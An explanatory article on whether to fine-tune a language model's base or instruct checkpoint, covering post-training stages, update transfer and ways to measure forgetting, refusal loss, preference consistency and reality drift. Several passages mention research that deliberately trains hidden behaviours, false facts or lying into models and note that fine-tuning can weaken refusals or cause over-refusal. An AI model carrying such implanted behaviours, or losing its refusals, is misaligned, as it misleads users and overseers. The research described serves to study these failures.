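# Fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model or a base model: what each choice can degrade

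## Base models, instruct models and the three ways to train them further

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on new data, usually far less than the model was first trained on. Many developers fine-tune a model they did not build, after downloading its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from a laboratory that has published them. Laboratories often publish two versions of a model. The base model continues whatever text it receives. The instruct model, which the laboratory makes by training the base model further, answers questions, follows instructions and refuses some requests. Developers can start from either version, but the choice matters because fine-tuning can damage what a model could do before. An instruct model has more learned behavior to damage, but a developer who starts from a base model must teach it to behave as an assistant.

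### How a base model becomes an instruct model

Developers train a language model in stages and save the weights after each one as a checkpoint, from which training can continue. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and its token counts show how much the stages differ in size.

Pre-training uses nearly all of the training data. It adjusts the model's weights so that, as the model processes web pages, academic papers and code, it gives a higher probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one) given the tokens before it. Olmo 3's pre-training used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Most of a model's knowledge about the world comes from this stage.

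Mid-training keeps the objective of pre-training but changes the data. The term has no standard definition; *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pre-training and post-training that is intermediate in length and has more specialised data than the general web mixture. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and the handling of long texts as the abilities that developers try to strengthen at this stage. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens, then trained on another 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model's size, so that it could take in texts of up to about 65,000 tokens.

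A base model has learned only to predict the next token and has not had any post-training. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and written-out reasoning in the mid-training mixture to prepare the model for post-training. A recent base model has therefore seen many questions with answers, but answering is not its default behavior. Given a question, it may answer or it may produce five more questions of the same sort, so a user often has to include a few worked examples in the prompt to show what is wanted. In *Shadow-FT*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) call the base model "a good learner yet a weak backbone".

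Everything after this point is post-training, and it commonly has three parts.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model conversations, each pairing a request with a good reply, and trains it to predict the reply. The model learns to answer requests. It also learns the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turns from its own.

Preference optimisation uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other, and shifts probability from the worse to the better. The usual method for open models is direct preference optimisation (DPO). It can shape qualities that are hard to teach by example alone, such as length. The Olmo 3 team, for example, chose pairs that encourage concise replies for the version meant for ordinary chat.

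In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A program can do the grading without a human judge when it can check the result, as with a sum, code, or an instruction to write exactly three paragraphs. Developers use reinforcement learning mainly to improve reasoning, coding and exact compliance with instructions.

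The order of the training stages varies. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares base models with their post-trained versions, includes Apertus 1.5 8B, an open model whose developers ran reinforcement learning before preference optimisation and then added a final alignment stage. It also includes a variant of Olmo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without supervised fine-tuning.

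An instruct model is a base model that has been post-trained to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Raschka, in *base vs instruct vs reasoning model*, distinguishes it from the reasoning model, a looser category for models trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Both are post-trained from a base model, so a developer who wants to fine-tune a reasoning model also has to choose between starting from it and starting from its base.

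### Which checkpoints developers release

Wu and colleagues say that a typical open release includes a base model and an instruct model at each size. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, does this for a large model too, listing V4-Flash-Base beside V4-Flash. However, Ettinger and colleagues point out that Qwen 3 32B, one of the strongest open models of its size when they wrote, has no released base model, so outsiders can fine-tune only the post-trained version.

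A few developers publish checkpoints from every stage of training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (Liu, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) releases six checkpoints of one model, saved after pre-training, mid-training, long-context extension, supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. The third is the one named "Base", so the name marks the end of all next-token training rather than the end of pre-training. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) also publishes its supervised fine-tuning data and preference pairs. Researchers can use such releases to find the stage at which a behaviour appears, and outsiders get some of the material they need to repeat post-training.

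Even when a base model has been released, a fine-tuning service may not offer it. *Models & Pricing*, the current catalogue from the fine-tuning company Thinking Machines, lists only two base models among many post-trained ones. An earlier catalogue, *Model Lineup*, listed seven, all of which the company retired on 12 June 2026. Developers who rely on such a service may therefore have few base models to choose from.

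### The three routes

Write θ_base for the weights of the base model and θ_inst for those of the instruct model. Both are lists of the same length, since post-training changes the values of the weights and leaves the architecture alone. Training on a new dataset D moves the weights, and the difference between where they end and where they began is the weight update, Δ. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, set this out for training on documents: the procedure looks for the Δ that makes the loss L(θ + Δ; D) as small as possible, where L is the average over the documents in D of

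−Σ_t log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

that is, of how improbable the model finds each token x_t given the tokens before it. Call the update Δ_inst if the search began at θ_inst and Δ_base if it began at θ_base. The data may be identical in the two cases. The updates will still differ, because the two models start with different probabilities and so have different errors to correct.

| Route | Finished model | What the developer needs |
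|---|---|---|
| Direct tuning | θ_inst + Δ_inst | The instruct checkpoint |
| Rebuilding | PostTrain(θ_base + Δ_base) | The base checkpoint, post-training data, and the computing power to run post-training |
| Update transfer | θ_inst + Δ_base | Both checkpoints |

Most people mean direct tuning when they talk about fine-tuning a chat model. Rebuilding means training the base model on the new data and then post-training the result. Post-training is the expensive step. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, it took about nine days of a 56-day schedule on a cluster of 1,024 high-end processors, partly because the team had to run its stages several times to find settings that worked.

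Update transfer trains the base model, as rebuilding does, but adds the resulting change to an instruct model that already exists. Wu and colleagues call this Shadow-FT, and Nutter and colleagues call it grafting. A line of algebra shows what it assumes:

θ_inst + Δ_base = (θ_base + Δ_base) + (θ_inst − θ_base).

The first bracket is the retrained base model, which is where rebuilding would start post-training. The second is the change that the publisher's post-training made to the original base model. Update transfer reuses that change, while rebuilding would compute a new one. The two routes arrive at the same weights only if post-training would change the retrained model just as it changed the original, and there is no general reason to expect that. In reinforcement learning, for instance, the model trains on replies that it wrote itself, so a retrained model that replies differently would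 also have different training data. How much this matters in practice has to be tested by experiment.

All three routes can change every weight, but many developers train a LoRA adapter instead. LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed, learns two thin matrices A and B, and uses W + AB in place of W. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16 (the narrow dimension of A and B), training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

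One common practice doesn't fit any single row of the table. A developer with question-and-answer data can train the base model on those data alone and use the result, θ_base + Δ_base, as the finished product. All of the model's post-training then comes from those data. That may be enough for a model that only sorts messages into categories. It is unlikely to be enough for an open-ended assistant, because the data may contain no examples of declining a request or handling one from outside the developer's field.

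### What a model can lose

Further training can do four kinds of damage, and a model may suffer one without the others.

The most familiar form of degradation is a loss of knowledge and skill. The model gets facts wrong that it used to get right, or it gets worse at arithmetic or coding.

A model can also keep its knowledge but become worse at following instructions. It may exceed a word limit, deviate from a required format, or produce a malformed tool call. If a firm's software has to read the model's output, these failures can matter more than a few lost facts.

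Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals and other safe behaviour, even when the new data contain nothing harmful. The model may start to comply with dangerous requests, or to refuse harmless ones that resemble them.

The remaining loss, and the least familiar, is in the consistency of a model's beliefs and preferences. A "belief" here is just the probability that a model gives to one answer over another. Nutter and colleagues are concerned about what they call reality drift, in which a model trained on documents about an invented company begins to treat unrelated invented companies as real. For preferences, they count it as damage when a model's choices become nearly random or depend on the order in which it sees the options. A changed preference alone is not a sign of damage, because a developer may legitimately want to change what a model prefers. Inconsistency also undermines research, because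 a team that trains a model to lie about one subject and then finds it lying about others cannot tell whether the lying has spread or the training has simply left the model confused.

A base model has the first of these things in full and little of the other three. It follows instructions unreliably, does not refuse consistently, and continues text in the voice of whatever author the prompt suggests, rather than keeping an assistant's steady point of view. Measuring only how much each model changes during fine-tuning therefore makes the base model look better than it is. For example, with invented figures, if an instruct model refuses 95 of 100 dangerous requests before fine-tuning and 80 afterwards, while a base model refuses 10 both times, the base model has lost nothing but the instruct model is still much safer. A fair comparison runs the same tests on the tuned instruct model and on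 the retrained base model after its own post-training. This counts all the faults of each route, including those caused by a hurried or low-budget post-training run.

### A firm with question-and-answer pairs, a laboratory with documents

How the routes compare depends on who is training the model and on what data. The first case is a firm with a few thousand question-and-answer pairs from its own field, perhaps taken from years of technical help-desk correspondence. It wants an assistant that answers such questions well and otherwise behaves like the model it downloaded. It can afford a fine-tuning run, but it has no post-training team and no access to the data the publisher used to make the instruct model. Wu and colleagues worked at about this scale. Their main training set had 2,000 examples from a general collection of instructions, and they added sets of 1,000 or 2,000 in medicine,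 coding and mathematics.

The advice such a firm will find is inconsistent. A reply in the forum thread *Base or Instruct version of LLM for fine tuning?* recommends the instruct model unless the user needs to adapt it to a new domain or align it quite differently. The exception for new domains could apply to the firm. Thinking Machines recommends base models only for research and for people who run all of post-training themselves. *What Model Should I Use for Fine-tuning?*, a guide from the fine-tuning software maker Unsloth, recommends the instruct model for fewer than 300 rows of data, either model for 300 to 1,000 rows, and the base model for more. By this rule the firm should choose the base model, but the guide also recommends starting with instruct models, which need less data. Unsloth gives no measurements to support the cut-offs.

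The other case is a laboratory that wants to instil values in its model. It writes down the principles the model should hold, generates many documents in which they appear (news articles, internal memos, evaluation reports), and trains on these by next-token prediction, as if they were ordinary pre-training text. This technique is called synthetic document fine-tuning. For Nutter and colleagues, the faithful way to apply it is to mix the documents into pre-training or mid-training and then run post-training as usual. The laboratory can do this because it has the base model and the post-training recipe, but it lacks the time to repeat all of post-training to see the effect of each revision to the documents. Common practice is therefore to train the finished instruct model on the documents instead.

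The firm's data are formatted like the conversations used in post-training, while the laboratory's data resemble pre-training text, so results from one setting may not carry over to the other. The laboratory also has more reason to worry about consistency, since it could hardly deploy a model that had learned the right values but could no longer distinguish what is real from what is not.

Opinions differ on what such developers should do. Some would start from the instruct model, because its publisher has already done post-training that few others could match and careful training can keep the damage small. Others would start from the base model, because post-training can then build on the new material and no later tuning run disturbs what post-training has taught. A third group would train the base model and add the weight update to the instruct model, expecting to get most of the benefit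 of the second approach from a single fine-tuning run.

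## How degradation is measured

To check whether fine-tuning has damaged a model, developers usually run a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, before and after training and compare the two scores. A lower score suggests damage, but a steady score doesn't rule it out, because the model may lose some correct answers and gain as many others. If the help-desk firm's model gets worse at questions about one product and equally better at questions about another, its average stays the same, but customers who own the first product now get wrong answers.

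### Counting losses and gains separately

Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare answers question by question. They tested nearly 30 pairs of models, each pair taken from before and after some stage of training. Take an invented benchmark of 100 questions, on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%:

| | Right after training | Wrong after training |
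|---|---|---|
| Right before training | 66 | 14 |
| Wrong before training | 4 | 16 |

Forgetting, F, is the share of all questions that the model got right before fine-tuning and wrong after, here 14%. Backward transfer, BT, is the share it got wrong before and right after, here 4%. The average shows only the difference between them, 10 points. If backward transfer had also been 14%, the average would not have changed, despite the same amount of forgetting. Harmon and colleagues applied both measures to a coding model and found that forgetting in some subjects rose from what they call low (under 10%) to moderate (10 to 20%).

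Some of these changes are luck, because a model can guess right on a multiple-choice question before training and wrong afterward without having forgotten anything. To estimate how often this happens, Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. On average, there are then k − 1 wrong guesses for each lucky one, so a model with accuracy a guesses correctly on about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of the questions. With four options, the 20 wrong answers before training imply about 6.7 lucky ones, so the model knew about 73 of the 80 answers it got right.

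A loss by chance needs a lucky answer before training and a wrong one after it:

F_chance = ((1 − a_pre)/(k − 1)) × (1 − a_post) = (0.20/3) × 0.30 = 0.02.

A gain by chance needs the reverse:

BT_chance = (1 − a_pre) × ((1 − a_post)/(k − 1)) = 0.20 × (0.30/3) = 0.02.

Subtracting these, and replacing any negative result with zero, gives a corrected forgetting of 12% and a corrected backward transfer of 2%. The two chance terms are always equal, so unless one of the results hits zero, the correction leaves the net change alone. (The paper's own illustration, a fall from 80% to 70% with 10% raw forgetting, puts the corrected figure at about 6%, but its formula gives 8%.)

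The correction is rough because it assumes that a model is equally likely to answer a question wrongly after training whether it previously knew the answer or guessed it. A model that did not know an answer before training probably still does not know it. Suppose a model scores 80% before and after training and neither learns nor forgets anything. It guesses afresh at about 27 of every 100 questions, and on average 5 lucky answers become wrong, but the formula allows for only 1.3. The correction can also be too large, because real models do not guess evenly, and one that always favours the same option will change its answers less often. Harmon and colleagues checked the formula against a stricter count that uses only questions on which two runs of the same model agree, and the two measures correlated closely across benchmarks.

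They also calculate the most a model could have forgotten. This ceiling is the share of answers the model knew rather than guessed at the start, (k × a_pre − 1)/(k − 1), or about 73% in the example. The ceiling on backward transfer uses the same expression with a_post in place of a_pre, which gives 60%. Ceilings matter most for weak models. If a model starts at 30% on a four-option test, little better than guessing, corrected forgetting cannot exceed 7%, so a developer can learn very little from a small loss.

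### Instruction-following and refusals

Knowledge benchmarks can miss a loss of instruction-following. The usual test for instruction-following is IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a length, a format or a required keyword. Nutter and colleagues add a test of tool use, in which the model must complete email tasks by writing function calls in one of two formats.

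Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, shows why both kinds of test are necessary. The team examined "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault they can study. Most still did well on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but their instruction-following dropped considerably, and none performed close to its starting model on the full set of tests. One commenter objected that some of these models had learned to play unusual characters, and that nobody should expect a relentlessly poetic model to obey precise instructions. The objection is fair, because a lower score counts as damage only if the developer did not intend the change that caused it.

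The same commenter questioned another of the team's measures, perplexity on web text, which is high when a model predicts ordinary web pages badly. Post-training moves a model away from predicting such pages, so comparing a base model with an instruct model on perplexity would penalise the instruct model for having been post-trained.

The basic measure for refusals is the harmful-compliance rate. The tester sends the model a set of dangerous requests, and a person or another model decides whether each reply gives the help requested. This rate is not enough by itself, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly. XSTest also tests for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. About half of its prompts are harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. The model should refuse the rest. A developer needs both rates, before and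 after training, to tell whether the model has become more careful or just refuses more requests of every kind.

Incoherence can also distort a safety score, because a model that produces nonsense gives no usable help with anything dangerous. Nutter and colleagues deal with this in an experiment on emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that can follow training on narrow harmful data. A judge model scores each reply out of 100 for alignment and for coherence, and they count a reply as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

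### Preferences

Preference decisiveness measures how strongly and consistently a model prefers some things to others. Nutter and colleagues take a fixed list of 500 items and present them two at a time, in random order, recording the probability that the model gives to each choice. They make 12,500 such comparisons and fit a statistical model to the results. It gives each item x an average utility μ(x), with random variation of a fixed size σ = 1 around it, so that the probability of preferring x to y is

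P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / (σ√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two items have the same average utility, the probability is 0.5. If they differ by about 1.8, it is 0.9.

Decisiveness is the average of |2P(x ≻ y) − 1| over all 124,750 possible pairs. A pair with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0, a pair with a probability of 0.9 contributes 0.8, and a certain choice contributes 1. A model that reversed all its preferences would keep the same score. The score falls when choices become random. It also falls when they depend on which item came first, because random ordering turns that bias into noise.

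The fitted utilities put all items on a single scale, so they cannot contain a cycle in which the model prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a. Nutter and colleagues therefore calculate the probability of a cycle separately, from the model's original answers. This probability would be 25% for a model that chose at random.

How a study counts unreadable replies can also affect its preference score. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, a 2026 study of whether models act on the preferences they state, uses a similar fitting method. It presents each pair of options in both orders and counts a reply that the software cannot read as half a vote for each option. This is a reasonable way to avoid discarding data, but in a study of fine-tuning damage it could make a formatting problem look like indecision. A team should report the number of unreadable replies alongside the preference score.

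Arcadia Alignment found that decisiveness also tends to rise with general ability across ordinary models, though less clearly among the strongest. The measure is therefore most useful for comparing versions of one model. A low score alone does not show that a model is broken, since the model may have good reason to be indifferent between many of the items.

### Beliefs about what is real

The test for reality drift uses names. Nutter and colleagues collected 50 real entities (Marie Curie, penicillin), 49 from well-known fiction (Sherlock Holmes, Narnia) and 47 that they made up and could not find on the web (Orrenhaus Labs). They put each into questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compare the probabilities of the two possible endings. The belief score b is the probability of "real" divided by the combined probability of both endings, after an adjustment for their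 length, averaged over seven phrasings and several system prompts. The separation is then

Sep = (average b for real entities) − (average b for made-up entities),

and reality drift is the separation before training minus the separation after it. With invented figures, suppose that a model starts with averages of 0.90 for real entities and 0.05 for made-up ones, and ends with 0.88 and 0.40. Its separation has fallen from 85 points to 48, a drift of 37, and nearly all of that comes from believing in things that do not exist. It is worth looking at the two averages as well as the gap, since a model that had begun to doubt penicillin could show the same drift.

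One weakness is that both endings may be improbable. For four of the seven phrasings, the smaller of the study's two main models typically gave them less than 5% of its total probability, so the score depended on a small part of what the model might have written. Nutter and colleagues therefore also let the models write replies freely and had another model judge whether each reply treated the entity as real. Results from the two methods correlated at 0.97 over 72 averages, though free replies generally showed larger gaps.

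Another weakness is the choice of phrasings. The test uses only the seven of fifteen on which the original instruct models separated real from made-up entities by more than 50 points. A test built from questions that the original model answers well tends to register any change as a loss. This should matter less when researchers compare two routes that both end in a modified version of that instruct model, because the bias applies to both.

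### Errors that mislead comparisons

A fair test prompts an instruct model through its chat template and a base model with a few worked examples. Harmon and colleagues took base models that had received extra training on code or mathematics and gave them the same chat-style prompt as instruct models, without worked examples. The results looked like heavy forgetting, but most of it disappeared when the prompt included worked examples, because the models still had the knowledge and the chat-style prompt had not brought it out.

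Worked examples cannot solve the problem for safety tests, because a prompt with three examples of polite refusal teaches the model to refuse. The result then reflects the prompt rather than the model. Harmon and colleagues therefore ran safety tests only when both models in a pair were instruct models. A developer who rebuilds cannot test refusals until post-training is finished.

Scoring software that looks for the answer in a fixed place can also make a change of format look like lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues saw coding models store the correct answer in a variable and print it, when the scoring program required a letter. When the options were numbers, other models replied with the number instead of the letter beside it. The team had a second language model read each response and pick out the answer, which mainly corrected the outliers and didn't change the overall trends. Failing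 to use the requested format is still a loss, but of instruction-following rather than knowledge.

Training settings can favour one starting point, and the most important is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. If a team finds the best rate for the instruct model and reuses it on the base model, the base model may look undamaged only because it learned too little. Nutter and colleagues took most of their settings from an earlier project that had fine-tuned instruct models. They then tried higher learning rates, larger adapters and longer training on one behaviour in one model, and their findings held in most of these variations. In another experiment, they lowered the learning rate for direct tuning, which reduced the damage to the model's arithmetic, but only by weakening the behaviour they were trying to instil. Results checked in these ways are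 more convincing than results from one shared configuration, though a full search of settings for each starting point would be better.

Chance affects both training and testing. Two training runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the order of the data and other random choices, produce different models. The same model can also answer a question differently when asked again. Harmon and colleagues ran every test with at least three seeds, which accounts for variation in testing but not in training, because they tested models that others had already trained and published. Nutter and colleagues trained three copies of one model by each route, and the difference between the routes on the real versus made-up test varied by only 7 points. Their test on a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, used a single training run.

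Small benchmarks add to the uncertainty. In the worked example, 18 answers changed: 14 were losses and 4 were gains. If losses and gains had been equally likely, a split at least that uneven would happen about 3% of the time, so the decline is probably real. With 7 losses and 2 gains, the figure would be about 18%, and a developer could not conclude much.

### Change from the start, or difference at the end

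These measures all need a baseline, either the model's own starting checkpoint or the finished model from a competing route. As the earlier refusal example showed, comparing with the starting checkpoint can make a base model look better than it should.

Whether a loss matters can also depend on the baseline. Suppose, again with invented figures, that direct tuning takes an instruct model from 78% to 73% on a knowledge test, while rebuilding takes a base model from 74% to 73%. Direct tuning caused a loss five times as large relative to the starting model, but the two final models are equally good, so a firm that can't afford post-training has no reason to regret using the instruct model. Harmon and colleagues compare each model only with its own starting checkpoint, so their results show how each model changed but not which start gives the better product.

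Researchers can also use F and BT for the second baseline by substituting the two finished models for "before" and "after". In the invented case, both models score 73%, but there could still be many questions that only one of them gets right.

If a rebuilt model turns out worse than the publisher's instruct model, the cause may be faults in the post-training rather than the new data. As a control, Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on ordinary web text instead of their synthetic documents, then gave it the same post-training, with 200,000 examples, as the model trained on the documents. They also used the control as the instruct model for direct tuning and update transfer, so all three routes relied on the same post-training recipe and the comparison isolates the effect of the route. A firm that could download the publisher's instruct model would also need to compare against that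 model, which it would otherwise use.

### Comparing routes at equal success

Training that teaches a model more also tends to degrade it more. A route that barely changes the model will therefore score well on every test in this section, and an untouched model will score best. To show that one route degrades the model less than another, researchers have to compare them when both have learned the new task equally well.

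Some published comparisons do not match methods on how strongly the model expresses the trained behaviour. When Nutter and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into Llama-3.3-70B, update transfer damaged the model's beliefs and preferences less than direct tuning did, but the behaviour was also 32 points weaker on a 100-point scale. Some of the difference in damage may therefore reflect weaker learning. Nutter and colleagues acknowledge that a more strongly expressed behaviour often comes with more damage, and they recommend that future work compare methods at matched strength.

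One experiment taught false facts to Qwen3-14B and compared direct tuning with update transfer at a similar strength of belief. The fully trained direct-tuning model believed the false facts more strongly than the update-transfer model did, scoring 93 out of 100 against 82. The comparison therefore included the earliest saved checkpoint from the direct-tuning run that had reached the update-transfer model's level on open-ended questions. That checkpoint's belief score was 84. On a combined score for reasoning, instruction-following and tool use, the original model had 79, the update-transfer model 78, the fully trained direct-tuning model 64 and the earlier checkpoint 66. Stopping early recovered only 2 or 3 points, so the stronger belief explains little of the damage in this case.

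Saved checkpoints make such a comparison possible with little extra compute, but they aren't a perfect substitute for separate runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run may have converged less than the final checkpoint of a short one. A more thorough comparison would run each route several times at different training strengths and plot damage against success.

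To measure success, the help-desk firm can use accuracy on questions that it kept out of the training data. A laboratory that instils values has a harder choice of measure, because a model can absorb the content of the documents without acting on it. In the Llama experiment, the update-transfer models scored slightly higher than the directly tuned ones on belief in the invented company and its AI system, but showed the intended behaviour much less. Matching the two routes on belief would have left a large difference in their behaviour, which is what the laboratory cares about.

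## The case for starting from the instruct model

Post-training is the part of a model's development that outsiders are least able to repeat, because it takes data preparation and experiments as well as computing power. *Intern-S1* (2025), a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory on an open model for scientific work, describes a supervised stage for which the team filtered its data, labelled them by subject and difficulty, and chose the mixture by experiment. The team then used reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task. If the help-desk firm starts from an instruct model, it gets the results of work like this, including the refusals, by downloading the model, and only has to avoid destroying them. Advocates of this approach expect the firm to manage that when the new training is small and resembles the conversations the model has already learned from.

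Harmon and colleagues measured part of what post-training adds by comparing instruct models with their own base models. On mathematics questions, after correction for guessing, instruction tuning gained Qwen2.5-7B 19.0% of the answers and lost it 4.2%, while Llama 3.1 8B gained 19.3% and lost 7.3%. But in a small "culture" category of questions about sport and film recommendations, the Llama model lost 25.3% and gained only 3.9%. Harmon and colleagues think the gains probably come from better use of knowledge the base model already had. If so, a developer's own fine-tuning might bring out the same knowledge from the base model, and the instruct model's advantage would be smaller than it seems.

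### A trial with both starting points

The *Intern-S1* team planned to train Qwen3, an open model, on another 5 trillion tokens, about half of them scientific text. To decide whether to start from the instruct or the base version, it ran a four-arm trial on a small model. In two arms, it fine-tuned the instruct model and the base model directly. In the other two, it first gave each model continued pre-training (further next-token training on documents) and then fine-tuned it.

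The instruct start did better only on the coding benchmark, and the two starts gave similar results elsewhere. Judging by performance after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the team concluded that an instruct model is an acceptable place to begin continued pre-training. This should reassure a laboratory that wants to train on documents and has only an instruct model. It gives little reason to prefer the instruct model if a laboratory has both versions and will run its own post-training. The trial compared benchmark scores and variety of output but not refusals or the consistency of preferences, so it can't settle the questions that matter most to a laboratory instilling values.

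To explain the coding result, the team distinguishes two possible effects of post-training. It might teach a skill that the base model lacks. A developer who starts from the base model then has to teach that skill again, and will fall short if the new data don't cover it. Or it might only get the model to use a skill it learned in pre-training. In that case, the developer's own fine-tuning can do the same for the base model, and both starting points lead to equal performance. The team guesses that the publisher's post-training had improved the model's coding but, in other subjects, had mostly got it to use skills it already had.

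This conjecture agrees with Harmon and colleagues' interpretation of the gains from instruction tuning, but the team proposed it to explain a result they had already seen, and did not separately measure what post-training had taught the model. If the conjecture is right, starting from the instruct model should help most when the publisher has trained a skill that the developer needs and cannot teach. For the help-desk firm, that skill might be calling software tools or keeping track of a long conversation. A developer who only wants to sort messages into categories may gain nothing from starting with the instruct model.

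### What happened to released models

Harmon and colleagues also examined models that other teams had trained to reason, some from base models and some from instruct models. Seven of them have 32 billion parameters and descend from Qwen2.5. The table covers five of these, omitting a second version of LIMO, which had similar results, and INTELLECT-2, which is discussed below. The last column is the ceiling on backward transfer, which estimates the finished model's knowledge as a share of answers. The same estimate was 72.3% for the original base model and 74.3% for the original instruct model.

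| Finished model | Start and amount of training | Forgetting | Backward transfer | Known at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | Base | 5.4% | 10.3% | 78.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Base | 6.0% | 10.0% | 77.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Instruct, light | 3.9% | 6.2% | 76.9% |
| LIMO-32B | Instruct, light | 2.6% | 6.2% | 78.8% |
| OpenThinker2-32B | Instruct, heavy | 2.9% | 5.3% | 77.3% |

The models trained from the base gained more, but part of that gain only brought them level with the instruct model. All five ended within two points of one another. LIMO, made by training the instruct model on a small dataset, answered about as many knowledge questions correctly as QwQ. In mathematics, QwQ scored slightly higher, at 92.2% to LIMO's 90.7%. Most of these benchmarks test general knowledge and everyday reasoning, so they may not reveal larger differences on the difficult problems people use reasoning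 models for.

Light training did less damage in larger models. Forgetting in the s1.1 family fell from 7.7% at 7 billion parameters to 5.3% at 14 billion and 3.9% at 32 billion. Harmon and colleagues say light training causes little forgetting and little gain, which is close to what the help-desk firm wants. However, Wu and colleagues, who favour update transfer, report losses from direct tuning on about 2,000 examples, so using a small dataset doesn't guarantee that the model will avoid damage.

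The results diverge with heavier training. At 7 billion parameters, OpenThinker3 forgot 8.4% and gained 9.7%, while the earlier OpenThinker forgot 12.6% and gained 7.7%. The OpenCodeReasoner models, trained narrowly on code, did much worse. The 7-billion-parameter version forgot 17.7% and gained 6.7%, and the share of answers it knew fell from 62.4% to 46.5%. Some of that loss may come from answers in the wrong format rather than lost knowledge, but that would still matter to a firm that chose the instruct model because it follows instructions. Harmon and colleagues suspect that a broad mixture of training data protects a model, though they found no single factor that explained the results.

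Two of the entries under heavy training should be interpreted with care. INTELLECT-2 forgot only 1.3%, but it also gained only 1.4%, and Harmon and colleagues suspect that its training hardly changed it. The mathematics model OpenMath2 has the worst forgetting in the study, 28.8%, but the ceilings on its forgetting match those of the Llama 3.1 8B base model in every subject where both appear. The 28.8% therefore seems to measure change from the base model, so it shouldn't count as evidence against starting from an instruct model.

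Fine-tuning from a base model can also cause serious damage. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which its developers trained from a mathematics base model, forgot 21.4% and gained 6.7%, largely because it followed the prompt poorly and sometimes produced stray text in several languages.

No two of these models form a controlled pair. Different teams trained them on different data, by different methods and for different lengths of time, and QwQ and LIMO share little beyond their ancestry. The results show that some instruct models lost little knowledge when trained on small datasets, but they don't show what would have happened if the same team had trained the base model on the same data.

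### Whether earlier instruction tuning protects a model

An older experiment did hold the data constant. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained two base models and an instruction-tuned version of each on the same five tasks in the same order: simplifying text, replying with empathy, asking questions, explaining how two sentences relate, and writing headlines. One pair was LLaMA-7B and Alpaca, which is LLaMA-7B fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions. The other was BLOOM-7.1B and BLOOMZ, which is BLOOM fine-tuned on a large multilingual collection of tasks. The table shows average accuracy before the first task and after the last.

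| | LLaMA (base) | Alpaca (tuned) | BLOOM (base) | BLOOMZ (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | 37.3 → 24.1 | 39.3 → 29.9 | 29.4 → 24.8 | 33.1 → 25.6 |
| Reasoning | 58.7 → 40.4 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 52.8 → 47.8 | 59.2 → 49.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 41.4 → 27.6 | 44.5 → 37.6 | 38.3 → 31.6 | 48.8 → 33.1 |

After training on five new tasks, Alpaca retained far more of its earlier abilities than LLaMA did. It also scored higher on all five tasks, so learning less doesn't explain the difference. Luo and colleagues conclude that general instruction tuning can reduce later forgetting.

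In the other pair, the instruction-tuned model, BLOOMZ, lost more than its base model, BLOOM, in all three areas, including more than twice as many points in reading comprehension. Luo and colleagues attribute this to its higher starting scores, which gave it more to lose. BLOOMZ still finished 0.8 to 1.5 points ahead in every area, and the two models had learned the new tasks about equally well. Its lead in domain knowledge means little, because both models ended near the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test.

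There are also reasons to doubt that the contrast between LLaMA and Alpaca would be as large today. LLaMA forgot a great deal, but it also learned poorly, scoring 54 on the explanation task where BLOOM scored 69, which suggests that the training settings didn't suit it. Each task was introduced with the prompt Alpaca's developers had used, so Alpaca already knew the format while LLaMA had to learn it. That supports the argument for well-matched training more than a general claim that instruct models resist forgetting. A developer can also get some of the protection without an instruct model. When Luo and colleagues mixed 10,000 of Alpaca's general instructions into LLaMA's training, its accuracy on the humanities part of the knowledge test fell from 34.7% to 30%, compared with 26.8% without them.

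A newer experiment asks whether a model learns better if it already carries an instruction update. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, subtracted an older base model from its fine-tuned version and added the difference to a newer base model:

θ_start = θ_new + (θ_old, tuned − θ_old).

Adding the difference in weights between an instruct model and its base to another base model can produce something close to an instruct model without any training. When the difference from Llama 3.0 was added to the Llama 3.1 base model, its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, rose from 36.4 to 83.3, above the 80.5 of Llama 3.1 Instruct.

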